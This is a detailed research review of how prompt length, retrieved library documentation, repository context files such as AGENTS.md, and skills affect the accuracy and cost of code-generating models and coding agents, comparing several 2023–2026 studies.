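Half of the *VeriContest* specifications are 26 lines or shorter, so length is an unlikely cause of worse code there. Length is a more plausible cause for manuals and long instruction files. Before 2025, the best-known problem with long prompts was that models tended to miss information near the middle and find it more easily at the beginning or end, an effect researchers called "lost in the middle".

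Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, showed that added text can hurt a model's performance even when the model can still find the information it needs. They inserted filler between a problem and the instruction to solve it. Two small open models could usually still recite the problem word for word, but solved it much less often. Accuracy fell even when the filler was only blank space, and even when the relevant text came immediately before the question.

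Larger models lost less on code. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 3.1 points on HumanEval, Claude 3.5 lost 4.8 and Gemini lost 1.8, or three to eight exercises each. Gemini lost 11 points with only 7,500 tokens, so the harm didn't grow steadily with length. All these models are now old.

Newer models show a similarly modest loss on LiveCodeBench. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put long irrelevant text before each problem, within an input limit of about 30,000 tokens. The pass rate fell from 87% to 85% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 89% to 88% for gpt-oss-120b. The models also reasoned 24% and 33% less, respectively, before answering. The researchers looked more closely at mathematics problems, where most of the lost reasoning was checking that the model would otherwise have done after finding a first answer.

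When a model checks its work less, its accuracy falls more on hard problems. On olympiad mathematics, adding 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare to the prompt lowered Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy from 74.5% to 67.8%. Replacing the plays with mathematical lemmas and proofs gave 68.0%. Rodionov and colleagues don't claim that these lemmas were useful for the problems, but the result suggests that text on the right subject is no safer than obviously irrelevant text.

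Earlier work in the same conversation harmed the code more than the long text did. After answering one unrelated problem, Qwen3.5-27B passed 81% of the LiveCodeBench problems and gpt-oss-120b passed 83%, each down six points.

Coding agents differ because they can search for what they need and run their code. In *Context Has a Price*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on open models up to 1,000 lines of relevant code from the repository, about 14,000 tokens, before the agents began fixing real software problems. The agents read and searched 18–34% less. On 217 fresh tasks, the share they solved didn't change, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than five percentage points either way. But the runs cost 33–42% more, even with a 90% discount on text the model had already processed, because the agent sends the whole prompt again at every step. The added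 code helped the agents find the place to edit with less searching, but it didn't help them judge whether an edit was right.

A shorter selection of code might work better than whole files. When Sam-Bodden gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the full text of every file it had to change, about 25,000 tokens, it solved 19 of 70 tasks in a single attempt. With only the code that needed editing, about 7,000 tokens, it solved 25. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the shorter version also showed where to make the edit.

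Comparing naturally short tasks with naturally long ones can make length look more harmful than it is, because long tasks tend to be harder. *ProgramDistill* (2026) checked for this by testing nine models on software tasks of increasing depth. Among tasks of equal depth, longer prompts were associated with only slightly lower scores (correlations between −0.20 and −0.05). Among runs of the same task, they were associated with slightly higher scores (+0.11).

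## Does library documentation help a model use unfamiliar code?

A library is a package of ready-made functions that programmers call from their own code. To call one correctly, a model needs its exact name and arguments (the values passed to it), which general programming skill can't supply. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, showed how much a model's knowledge of these details depends on the training data. They asked models to call functions from Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud libraries, and counted how often each function appeared in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. GPT-4o wrote a valid call for 93.7% of the functions that appeared more than 100 times, but for only 38.6% of those that appeared ten times or fewer. A company's private library doesn't appear in that collection. Many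 tasks with such a library fail for lack of information (a large g in the accounting above), so documentation can help a lot.

### How retrieval works, and where it fails

A whole manual is usually too long to put in the prompt, so tools insert only the pages that seem relevant. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It has four steps:

1. A program splits the documentation into pieces, often one page per function, and stores them in a searchable index.
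2. It compares the request, or the unfinished code, with every page and ranks the pages by similarity. BM25, a common method, looks for shared words and gives rare words more weight. Other methods turn each text into a list of numbers and look for lists that are close together.
3. It copies the best matches, often three to five pages, into the prompt.
4. The model writes the code with those pages in its context.

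The search can miss the right page, or the model can misuse the right page once it has it. If R is the share of tasks where the search finds the right page, then

pass rate = R × (pass rate with the right page) + (1 − R) × (pass rate with only wrong pages)

Suppose, for illustration, that a model passes 80% of tasks when its prompt includes the right documentation page and 30% when it doesn't. If the search for that page succeeds half the time, the model passes 55% of tasks. Better documentation would raise the 80% figure, but a better search could raise the overall pass rate by up to 25 points with the same documentation.

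Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, studied both kinds of failure with four relatively uncommon Python libraries. Polars, Ibis and GeoPandas are for data analysis, and Ivy is for machine learning. The researchers built one task for each of 1,017 functions. The model saw a few lines of code and the output they should produce, and had to fill in the missing function call. Four models did the tasks without documentation and then with five pages found by BM25. Their average pass rates were:

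| Library | No documentation | Five retrieved pages |
|---|---|---|
| Polars | 18% | 59% |
| Ibis | 19% | 57% |
| GeoPandas | 22% | 63% |
| Ivy | 41% | 76% |

These are increases of 83% to 220% over the original pass rates. The strongest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, solved 44.9% of the tasks with the pages but not without them, and 4.1% without the pages but not with them. It solved another 11.8% when given only the correct page, which Chen and colleagues attribute to searches that had missed that page.

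Sometimes the search found the correct page, but the model still used the wrong function. For a task that needed Polars's `starts_with`, BM25 also returned the page for `ends_with`, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B used `ends_with` instead. It solved the task when given only the correct page. No model could correctly call a function with eight parameters, even with the correct page.

Search is harder when the user describes the goal in ordinary language. In a separate test on Polars, the researchers replaced the unfinished code with a written request. BM25 then found the right page for only 31% of tasks, but the pages still raised the average pass rate from 21% to 43%.

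All these figures are closer to the upper limit of what retrieval can do than to what a programmer should expect. The researchers wanted to find that limit, so they made each task from an example in the documentation and left the example in the function's page. The right page therefore contained the answer.

### Prose, parameter lists and examples

Chen and colleagues removed one part of each documentation page at a time to see which parts mattered. Removing the code examples did by far the most damage, lowering Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's pass rates on the four libraries from 66–82% to 22–39%. Removing the descriptions made little difference, and removing the parameter lists, which explain each argument, helped slightly.

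Much of that loss came from the search. BM25 matched unfinished code against pages that contained the same code, and without the examples it found the right page for no more than a third of tasks. When the researchers gave the model the right page directly, removing the example lowered its pass rates from 79–90% to 56–84%. Some of this remaining loss must come from removing the answer.

A further test separated the value of an example from the value of having the answer. For 133 Ivy functions with more than one example, the researchers put an example in the page that differed from the task. They gave the model the right page each time:

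| Pass rate | No page | Full page | Page without example | Example only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 55.6% | 83.5% | 84.2% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.6% | 79.0% | 82.7% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 40.6% | 69.2% | 79.7% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 44.4% | 66.2% | 78.2% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.9% | 85.0% | 83.5% | 74.4% |

Documentation still helped every model a great deal, so the benefit doesn't depend on the page containing the answer. Four of the five models in the table did better without the example, because they often copied details from it that didn't fit. In one task, a function needed the setting "SAME", but Qwen2.5-Coder-32B copied "VALID" from the example. It got the task right after the researchers added four more examples, two with each setting. The fifth model is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers,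 and it solved only two more of the 133 tasks with the example.

Jain and colleagues found that the argument list was the most useful part of a function's documentation. They tested StarCoder2-3B, a small model, on cloud functions, giving it all, part or none of the correct page for each one. Without documentation, the model wrote valid calls for 41.8% of functions. This rose to 53.2% with a description, and to 86.8% with just the function's name and a list of its required and optional arguments. The full page reached 88.8% but used 13 times as many tokens as the list.

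The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Jain and colleagues counted a call as valid if its arguments matched what the function accepts, whether or not it did the job, so a list of arguments gives a model the information it needs to make a valid call. When Chen and colleagues removed the parameter lists, the descriptions still included each function's signature, which names its arguments.

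An older study gives stronger evidence that examples help, because its examples couldn't give away the answer. In *How Effective Are They?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) asked models to write fuzz drivers, small programs that feed a function random input to look for crashes. They removed existing fuzz drivers from the examples. They tested 86 functions from 30 C projects and counted a function as solved if any of up to 40 attempts worked. At one typical setting, GPT-4 solved 41 functions when given only each function's declaration, 40 with documentation added, and 63 with an example of the function in use.

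Across the models and settings, examples more than doubled the number of functions solved but used about ten times as many tokens. Prose documentation added little, partly because only 49 of the 86 functions had any. What existed was usually a short summary that rarely covered details such as which other functions a program must call first. For instance, one graph library stops the whole program when it receives bad input, which ruins a fuzz test unless the driver first changes how the library handles errors. Documentation could have stated this, but the models learned it from one of the project's own tests. A project's test and example files were among the best sources.

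### When the library has changed

Libraries change between versions, and a model's training data mixes those versions together. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 problems that each require a specific version of a Python library. In one, GPT-4o-mini had to draw a chart with Seaborn 0.13.0 but used the argument `bw`, which that version had replaced with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

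The versions were old enough for most of the models to have seen them in training, so the hard part was picking the right one. Adding three retrieved documentation pages raised GPT-4.1's pass rate from 48.5% to 58.5%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 48.8% to 56.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.0% to 56.7%. The search found only about half of the relevant pages, which probably limited the gains. No model solved more than 60% of the problems with retrieval.

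In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) left out the search step and tested changes too recent for the models to know. They asked 11 older models to write a short program demonstrating each of 270 changes made to Python libraries after December 2023. Every prompt included a brief note about the change. Adding the function's full documentation raised the share of programs that made at least some use of the change from 74.6% to 92.9%. Of those programs, the share that ran without an error rose from 42.6% to 66.4%.

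Using the study's counts, one can work out how many of all the programs both used the change and ran:

| Type of change | Note only | Note and documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Function replaced by another (45) | 31% | 73% |
| Function modified (128) | 35% | 50% |
| New function (97) | 33% | 61% |
| All changes (270) | 34% | 58% |

Documentation helped least with modified functions, and it made some models worse at them. GPT-4o-mini wrote 94 working programs for the modified functions from the note alone and 87 with the documentation. CodeLlama-13B's count fell from 44 to 17. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a small change to a familiar function, such as a reordered argument, conflicts most with what the model has learned. That could explain why modified functions are hard, but not why documentation with the correct arguments would make results worse. Telling the models to reason first and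 then check their code against the documentation raised the share of programs that ran from 66.4% to about 74%. A program that runs can still give wrong results, so the study measures correctness less well than hidden tests would.

Naming a library's version in the prompt is much easier than supplying its documentation, but it doesn't seem to help. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) had 13 models fill in a missing function call in real code that used the scientific libraries PyTorch, NumPy or SciPy. Adding a description of the function, with its name removed, raised accuracy by 10–20 points. Stating the library's version as well didn't raise it further. The researchers think this is because the models have no separate knowledge of each version.

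The gain from the description came only partly from library knowledge, because the description also told the model which function the original programmer had wanted, much as a task specification would, and the scoring accepted only that function. Still, even recent models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5–10 points lower on functions that had changed between versions than on those that hadn't. All the models answered without tools. When three of them were allowed to reason first, their scores rose but the gap remained.

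Coding agents can look things up, but Cipollone and colleagues point out that an agent does so only when it recognises it is missing something. If the agent knows an older function that still works in the new version, its code runs without an error and nothing prompts a search. In an example from *RustEvo^2* (2025), a model used a newer, more concise Rust function correctly only after being told about the change. Next.js adds a warning about changed functions to some context files, and this could prompt agents to search.

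One recent system retrieves documentation and automatically checks the resulting code. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested it on 300 tasks with five models and found that correctness improved by up to 16%. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, gained the most, but GPT-5 also improved. Because the system added both documentation and checks, the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the documentation.

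### Documentation for functions the model already knows

If a model already knows a function, the right page can't add much and a wrong one can do harm. Jain and colleagues tested this with a search that they had set to find the right page exactly half the time. They inserted one page before every task:

| Valid calls by GPT-4o | No documentation | Always one page | A page only when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
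| Rare functions | 38.6% | 47.9% | 55.4% |
| Common functions | 93.7% | 54.6% | 94.2% |
| All functions | 66.4% | 51.5% | 74.6% |

Wrong pages caused most of the 39-point loss on common functions. If GPT-4o's accuracy stayed at about 94% with the right page, it must have written a valid call only about 15% of the time when given a wrong page. The prompt included an instruction to use the page as a reference, and the model apparently followed it even when the page described a different function.

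For the last column, the researchers let the model write a first attempt without documentation. They inserted a page only if the function it named didn't exist, or if the model had given any part of the name a probability below 0.8. They inserted pages for 3% of the common functions and 51% of the rare ones. This selective approach removed the harm and did better on rare functions than inserting a page every time.

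Documentation can still help with a popular library. Chen and colleagues repeated their test on 139 functions from Pandas, which appears in millions of public code files. Five retrieved pages raised the average pass rate from 56% to 80%, and the correct page alone raised it to 91%. Those pages again contained the answers, so the gains are inflated. But the 56% pass rate without documentation shows that the models didn't know all of Pandas well. The benefit depends on how well the model knows the particular function, and a library's popularity is only a rough guide to that.

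### Does the documentation fully describe the code?

Retrieval can only supply information that somebody wrote down. For example, the documentation for one function in html2text, a program that converts web pages to plain text, reads "Soft breaks". This is accurate, but it doesn't mention that the function changes two settings, which affect how later text is formatted.

Eghbali, Liu and Pradel (2026), in *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence*, propose a test for completeness. They call documentation equivalent to a function if a model can rebuild the function from it, given the rest of the file. The new code may look different as long as it behaves the same. Their tool, Documentary, tries to produce such documentation:

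1. A model writes the function from the existing documentation, without seeing the original code.
2. The same model compares its version with the original and lists the differences.
3. If there are any, it revises the documentation to cover them, and the cycle repeats, by default up to five times.

The researchers tested Documentary on 238 Python functions with GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, and ran each project's tests on the rebuilt code. Documentary's text was enough to rebuild 53.4% of the functions, compared with 34.0% when the model wrote documentation in one step. When the model judged the documentation equivalent to the function, the rebuilt code passed the tests only 66.4% of the time. Results were best when the documentation could be no longer than the function itself.

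Another experiment tested whether complete documentation helps a model understand code. Given a function's signature and documentation, GPT-4.1 nano had to fill in the expected value missing from a test. It got 58.3% of 480 values right with the original documentation, 70.2% with documentation written in one step, and 74.2% with Documentary's. The paper's abstract puts the improvement at 12.8–24.5%, but the detailed results show a gain of 15.9 points over the original documentation and 4.0 over the one-step version. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a model describe the code at all, and repeated checking added a little more.

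Predicting what a function returns tests understanding, but a model that can do this may still write faulty code. It could call the function at the wrong point in a program or choose it when another was needed. Rebuilding a function does involve writing code, but Documentary generated the description with access to the finished function, which someone asking for new code doesn't have. The experiments suggest that fuller documentation would help a model use existing functions, but they didn't test this directly.

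Eleven programmers also edited unfamiliar code using either the original documentation or Documentary's. They rated Documentary's more helpful for understanding the code (3.8 out of 5, against 2.6) and for changing it (2.9 against 2.2), but they averaged 6.48 minutes per task with either one.

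## Do repository context files help coding agents complete tasks?

Retrieval selects documentation for each task, whereas a context file such as AGENTS.md is in the prompt for every task. An agent can also find much of the file's content elsewhere in the repository by reading the README, the build scripts or the neighbouring code. Few tasks should therefore fail because the agent lacks information that only the context file contains (a small g in the accounting above). The two studies that used hidden tests to evaluate ordinary context files found no detectable improvement over having no file, though the files clearly changed how agents worked and what the work cost.

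### 438 tasks, with and without the file

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested four pairings of agent and model: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 Mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder, a smaller open model. Each pairing attempted every task once in each condition.

Three hundred of the tasks came from SWE-bench Lite, a standard collection of real problem reports from 11 popular Python projects. None of these projects had a context file, so the researchers had each agent write one, using the method the agent's developer recommends. Many agents have a built-in command for this, usually called `/init`, which makes the agent explore and summarise the repository.

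To test context files written by developers, the researchers built a new set of 138 tasks from 12 less popular Python projects. The projects' context files averaged 641 words, and the shortest had 24. The tasks came from pull requests (proposed changes to a project). Many had no usable tests, so a language model wrote some, and the researchers checked that these failed on the old code and passed on the developers' solution. They also reviewed the tests by hand and loosened them for 25 tasks, for instance where a test required the exact wording of an error message.

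| Pass rate | SWE-bench Lite, no file | SWE-bench Lite, model-written file | New tasks, no file | New tasks, model-written file | New tasks, developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9% | 58.7% | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 54.4% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 Mini | 47.7% | 47.6% | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B | 31.1% | 32.4% | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
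| Average | 48.8% | 48.3% | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Model-written files lowered the average pass rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and by about 2 points on the new tasks. Developer-written files raised it by 2.4 points. All three changes could easily be chance (p = 0.87, 0.37 and 0.21, where p is the probability of a difference at least that large if the files had no effect). The results for individual agents are noisier still. With the developers' files, Qwen Code's gain of 7.9 points means it solved 11 more tasks, and Claude Code's loss of 2.9 points means it solved four fewer.

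Developers' files may still have an effect. By a rough calculation from the p-value, the true average effect could range from a loss of about one point to a gain of about six, and a gain of six points would matter to a team that runs agents all day.

The developers' files beat the model-written ones by 4.2 points (p = 0.038), which the paper reports as a relative difference of 7%. This is the only statistically significant difference in correctness among these comparisons, and it matters because generated files are common. Zarzycki found text typical of an `/init` command in 15.8% of the popular projects that had context files. That figure mostly counts Claude Code's command, since others leave fewer recognisable traces. However, 82% of those files had been edited since their creation, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues tested model-written files unedited.

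Summaries of this study often describe a worse result than the revised paper, which reports no significant effect. The abstract of the first version, which Gloaguen and colleagues also put on their laboratory's website, stated that context files "generally reduce task success rates". *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026), a study of five Python libraries from October, still repeats that wording as Gloaguen and colleagues' main finding.

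### Agents followed the files and gained little

Agents mostly followed the instructions in the context files, so poor adherence doesn't explain the lack of improvement. They used uv, a tool for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when it was mentioned in the context file, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it wasn't. They used tools specific to the repository 2.5 times per task when those tools were listed in the file and fewer than 0.05 times otherwise. With a context file, they also ran more tests, searched more and read more files.

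Gloaguen and colleagues found that context files didn't meaningfully reduce the number of steps any agent took before it first opened or edited a file that the developers had changed in their own solution. Eight of the 12 developers' context files, and nearly all those written by three of the four models, had an overview of the repository, which should help an agent find the right place to work. GPT-5.1 Mini took longer with context files, partly because it looked for the context file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, although the text was already in its prompt.

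The researchers suspected that model-written files mostly repeat the project's existing documentation. To test this, they generated the context files as before, then deleted every Markdown file, all example code and the `docs` folder from the repositories. They reran the new tasks with every agent except Claude Code, which they left out to save money. The model-written files now raised the pass rate by 2.7 points on average and did better than the developers' files. The model had written its files before the deletion, so they preserved some of the deleted material.

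A gain of 2.7 points is weak evidence by itself, because it is close to the 2.4 points that could be due to chance in the main experiment. But it is consistent with context files helping only when they supply something the agent can't get elsewhere. The researchers note that this may also explain why some developers report clear improvements, since many small projects have hardly any documentation.

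Changing how the files were generated made no consistent difference. When GPT-5.1 Mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder used files written by stronger models, their pass rates rose by 2 points on SWE-bench Lite but fell by 3 on the new tasks. Swapping the instructions that Codex and Claude Code use to generate files produced similarly mixed results. Agents did no better or worse with longer files than with shorter ones.

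The researchers also removed one kind of content at a time from the model-written files and reran GPT-5.2:

| GPT-5.2's pass rate | Full file | No testing instructions | No overview | No tool instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 68.1% | 66.7% | 62.3% | 63.8% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 54.4% | 57.7% | 54.2% | 53.7% |

No change in the table is statistically significant. The paper concludes that overviews are not helpful, and the step counts support that. The drop from 68.1% to 62.3% without an overview is some reason to doubt this conclusion, although there is no similar drop on SWE-bench Lite.

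### The task description mattered more

The new tasks had unusually good descriptions, which may have left less for a context file to add. Many of the original pull requests were vague, and some had no description, so the researchers had a language model write a new description for each task from the developers' text, any linked problem reports and the finished solution. Each had sections for the steps to reproduce the problem, the expected behaviour and, for new features, a precise specification. The researchers inspected the descriptions and found none that revealed the solution.

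They then rewrote the SWE-bench Lite descriptions in the same way, which shows how much this step is worth:

| Pass rate on SWE-bench Lite | Original description | Rewritten description | Rewritten description and model-written file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 57.0% | 70.8% | 66.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B | 30.3% | 46.9% | 44.9% |

Rewriting the description added 14 to 17 points, several times the largest average effect of a context file in the study. Some of that gain may come from the model having seen the solution, even if the model didn't reveal it outright.

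The generated files weren't useful with poor task descriptions either. With the original SWE-bench descriptions, adding a generated file lowered GPT-5.2's pass rate by 2 points and raised Qwen3-30B-Coder's by 2. But the researchers tested the developers' files only with the rewritten descriptions, so a file that explains how a project handles errors might help more when the request is a single vague line.

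The hidden tests also don't measure everything that people write context files for, such as keeping to a project's code conventions. A maintainer might accept more of an agent's changes when it has a context file, even if the pass rate stays the same. Gloaguen and colleagues still recommend the files for stating unusual practices that the README doesn't cover. They tested only Python projects, and models are trained on so much Python that their training may already cover the usual tools. Context files could add more useful information for less common languages.

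### What the agents lacked when they failed

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents*, looked more closely at why agents fail. He ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17, all from three Python projects whose developers had written context files. The projects were pdm, a package manager; opshin, a specialised compiler; and Firebase's library for administering its cloud services. Khatri rated all three files good or excellent by his own criteria.

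Each agent attempted each task three times in each of three conditions. In one, it had no context file. In another, Khatri put the whole file into the prompt. In the last, the agent got a hint to consult a small wiki in the repository and could read the pages it wanted. For opshin, the wiki had the same content as the context file. For the other two projects, it was a broader generated guide with roughly 10 and 18 times as many words. After dropping three runs that crashed or ran out of time, Khatri had 288 results:

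| Pass rate | No file | Whole file in the prompt | Wiki to consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

For Claude Code, the first column differs from the others by one run out of 45. On most tasks, an agent either passed all nine attempts or failed all nine, so only a few tasks could show an effect. Khatri had added four tasks that Codex sometimes solved, but context didn't help there either. Codex passed 58% of its attempts without context and 42% in each of the other conditions. The study is small, and Khatri estimated by simulation that it would often miss even a 30-point effect, so its pass rates alone are much weaker evidence than those of Gloaguen and colleagues.

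The failures tell us more. Khatri examined runs in which the code failed only one to four hidden tests, since one more piece of information might have been enough to make it pass. He describes four such tasks:

- **Optimising union types in opshin.** The agent built the whole optimisation but introduced a bug.
- **Working out a variable's type in opshin.** The compiler had to infer the type from a combination of a type check and an assertion, which takes careful reasoning about the type system.
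- **Rejecting certain arguments in opshin.** The check had to cover version 2 of a kind of program called a validator. The agent had learned the rule for version 3 from the code but connected the check wrongly.
- **Refreshing login tokens in Firebase.** The library had to renew a token proactively. The agent made it react to a failure by trying again.

Khatri concludes that the agents lacked implementation skill, not knowledge of the repository. That fits the first two tasks well, but the others are less clear. "Renew the token before it expires" is a requirement that would fit in one sentence, and Khatri himself describes the gap in the validator task as one of exact behavioural specification. Those agents may have lacked information about the particular change, which belongs in the task specification rather than in a general guide to the project.

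He also tested whether the existing context files could prevent such failures. He chose the validator and token tasks, where a project convention seemed most likely to help, and ran both agents on each task three more times per condition, for 36 runs in total. Codex failed all 18 of its runs, though it came within one test of passing the token task. Claude Code failed all nine attempts at the validator task. It solved the token task in two of three attempts without context, one of three with the file and none of three with the wiki. Three attempts per condition are far too few to show that context did harm, but the files evidently didn't contain a decisive fact.

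Both tasks came from projects with general files, so Khatri's test can't show what happens when a file contains a fact that the agent needs and can't infer.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists three possible explanations for null results like these: the average effect may be small, gains on some tasks may cancel losses on others, or the experiment may be too small to detect the effect. Khatri's study can't distinguish among them. The larger study makes a big average effect unlikely, at least for Python projects and precise requests, but its averages could well hide gains and losses that partly cancel.

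### A study in which any rules seemed to help

In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported a much better result for rule files. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.6 three times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, another selection of real problem reports. They kept the 58 tasks that Claude Code solved once or twice, where a rule file had the best chance of making a difference. They then compared seven kinds of rule file with no rules on those tasks.

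All seven beat the 50.0% baseline, by 6.9 to 13.8 points. The content hardly seemed to matter. Files drawn at random from public repositories and rules the researchers had carefully chosen both scored 63.8%. Rules for a different kind of programming scored 58.6%, compared with 56.9% for rules that matched the task. The researchers suggest that any set of instructions makes the agent work more carefully.

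An unusually low baseline would explain the pattern just as well. No single comparison was statistically significant, so the researchers relied on all seven pointing the same way (p = 0.008). That p-value assumes the comparisons are independent, but all seven used the same 58 runs without rules. If the agent did unusually badly in those runs, every rule file would appear to help. In the study's next experiment, on the same tasks, the agent solved 60.3% without rules. Against that baseline, the best files gained only 3.5 points, and several did worse than no file.

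Selecting borderline tasks also magnifies the effect. A gain of 13.8 percentage points on 58 tasks is eight more tasks completed, or 1.6% of the full collection. If the rules left the other 442 tasks unchanged, the overall gain would be too small for either of the earlier studies to detect. Zhang and colleagues also excluded project-specific rules, which made up 64.9% of the rules they collected, so their experiment tested general advice more than knowledge of a repository.

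One of their observations may still be useful to people who write these files. They took 18 curated rules, removed one at a time, and tested the rest on 35 borderline tasks. Removing "do not refactor unrelated code" lowered the pass rate by 20 points, or seven tasks (p = 0.016). The three rules whose removal lowered the pass rate were all prohibitions, and the four whose removal raised it were all positive instructions, such as following the code style or handling edge cases. The researchers call this suggestive, because the result for the refactoring rule wouldn't survive a strict correction for testing 18 rules, and the pattern disappears if only changes of more than 10 points are counted.

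### Do the files save time and money?

In the experiment of Gloaguen and colleagues, context files made the work more expensive for every pairing of agent and model. These are the average costs of one attempt at a new task:

| Cost per task | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | $1.15 | $1.33 | $1.30 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | $0.38 | $0.57 | $0.54 |
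| Codex, GPT-5.1 Mini | $0.18 | $0.20 | $0.19 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B | $0.13 | $0.15 | $0.15 |

Averaged over the four pairings, model-written files raised the cost by 23% on these tasks and 20% on SWE-bench Lite. Developers' files raised it by about 19%. Unlike the changes in correctness, these increases are statistically significant.

The added cost came mainly from the agents doing more work. They took two to four more steps per task on average, and with the developers' files GPT-5.2 produced 20% more reasoning tokens, the text a model writes to itself before acting. Reading a longer prompt added little, since the cost of a task showed no clear relation to the length of the file. Testing instructions accounted for much of the expense. When the researchers removed them from the model-written files, GPT-5.2's cost per task fell by 21% on the new tasks and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, with no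 significant change in its pass rate. Removing the instructions about tools lowered the cost by 17% on SWE-bench Lite but not on the new tasks.

A more expensive attempt can still be worthwhile if it succeeds more often. Dividing the cost per attempt by the pass rate gives the cost per solved task. For Codex with GPT-5.2, that was $0.58 without a file and $0.79 with the developers' file. For Qwen Code, it was about $0.28 either way, because the higher pass rate with the file offset the higher cost per attempt.

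Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found savings instead. They took 124 small pull requests from ten projects and had Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, recreate each change with and without the project's AGENTS.md. They measured the running time and the number of tokens:

| | Median without file | Median with file | Change in median | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
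| Running time | 98.6 s | 70.3 s | −28.6% | −20.3% |
| Output tokens | 2,925 | 2,440 | −16.6% | −20.1% |
| Input tokens | 116,609 | 120,587 | +3.4% | −9.7% |

The often quoted saving of 16.6% covers only output tokens, the text that the model writes. The agents used about 40 times as many input tokens, which include everything the agent sends to the model at each step. The median number of input tokens rose slightly. Their mean fell because the file mainly shortened a few runs with very high token use. Only the changes in running time and output tokens were statistically significant.

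Lulla and colleagues didn't test correctness, so the two studies can't contradict each other about it. They looked at 50 of the results to make sure the agent had made a real attempt, but they didn't run the code against tests. An agent that stops too early also saves time and tokens, so some of the savings could come from worse work. The studies' results on cost do point in opposite directions, even though both used Codex with closely related models.

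The choice of files may explain part of this. Lulla and colleagues started with 89 projects, kept the 26 whose AGENTS.md covered conventions, code structure and a project description, and drew ten of them at random. Gloaguen and colleagues chose projects on other criteria and used whatever files they had. If more of those files required extra testing, the agents would have done more work. Lulla and colleagues suspect that a description of the project's structure saves the agent from exploring, but they didn't examine what the agent did during the runs. Gloaguen and colleagues did examine this, and they saw more exploration with a file. The tasks also differed in size. Lulla and colleagues limited theirs to changes of at most 100 lines in at most five files, while the changes in Gloaguen and colleagues' study averaged 119 lines and one ran to 1,973.

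Costs also vary widely from run to run. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that OpenAI helped to found, published a small trial in which an engineer tested GitHub's Copilot agent on the same tasks with and without a twelve-line AGENTS.md. In a single pair of runs on the harder of two tasks, the agent with the file was 44% slower and 41% more expensive for identical output. The engineer then ran each condition five times and judged that first comparison misleading. A developer who tries a context file once learns almost nothing from the bill, while averages over 124 or 138 tasks are much more reliable.

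A specific warning in a context file can reduce an agent's work, unlike a general instruction, which would add to it. The opshin context file includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. In Khatri's study, Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file, 2.44 times with the file in its prompt, and 1.67 times with the wiki. Its running time fell from about 45 minutes to 34. Khatri noticed this only after the fact, on five tasks, and the difference could be due to chance. Codex showed no such saving, and on the Firebase tasks, where the tests are fast, Claude Code took 82 seconds longer with context.

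## Do written task guides, called skills, help more than general files?

An agent loads a skill only when it seems relevant, so a skill can go into detail about one kind of task in a way that a context file can't. Skills produced large gains on specialist tasks that researchers had picked partly because a skill helped with them. On everyday programming tasks, skills left the average result almost unchanged or made it slightly worse. The main experiments didn't compare a skill with a context file on the same tasks, so they don't directly show which helps more.

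### How an agent finds and opens a skill

A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which contains the skill's name, a short description and the instructions. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents, but usually doesn't. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) downloaded 767,430 published skills and found that 59.9% had only SKILL.md. Half of the SKILL.md files were shorter than about 1,200 tokens.

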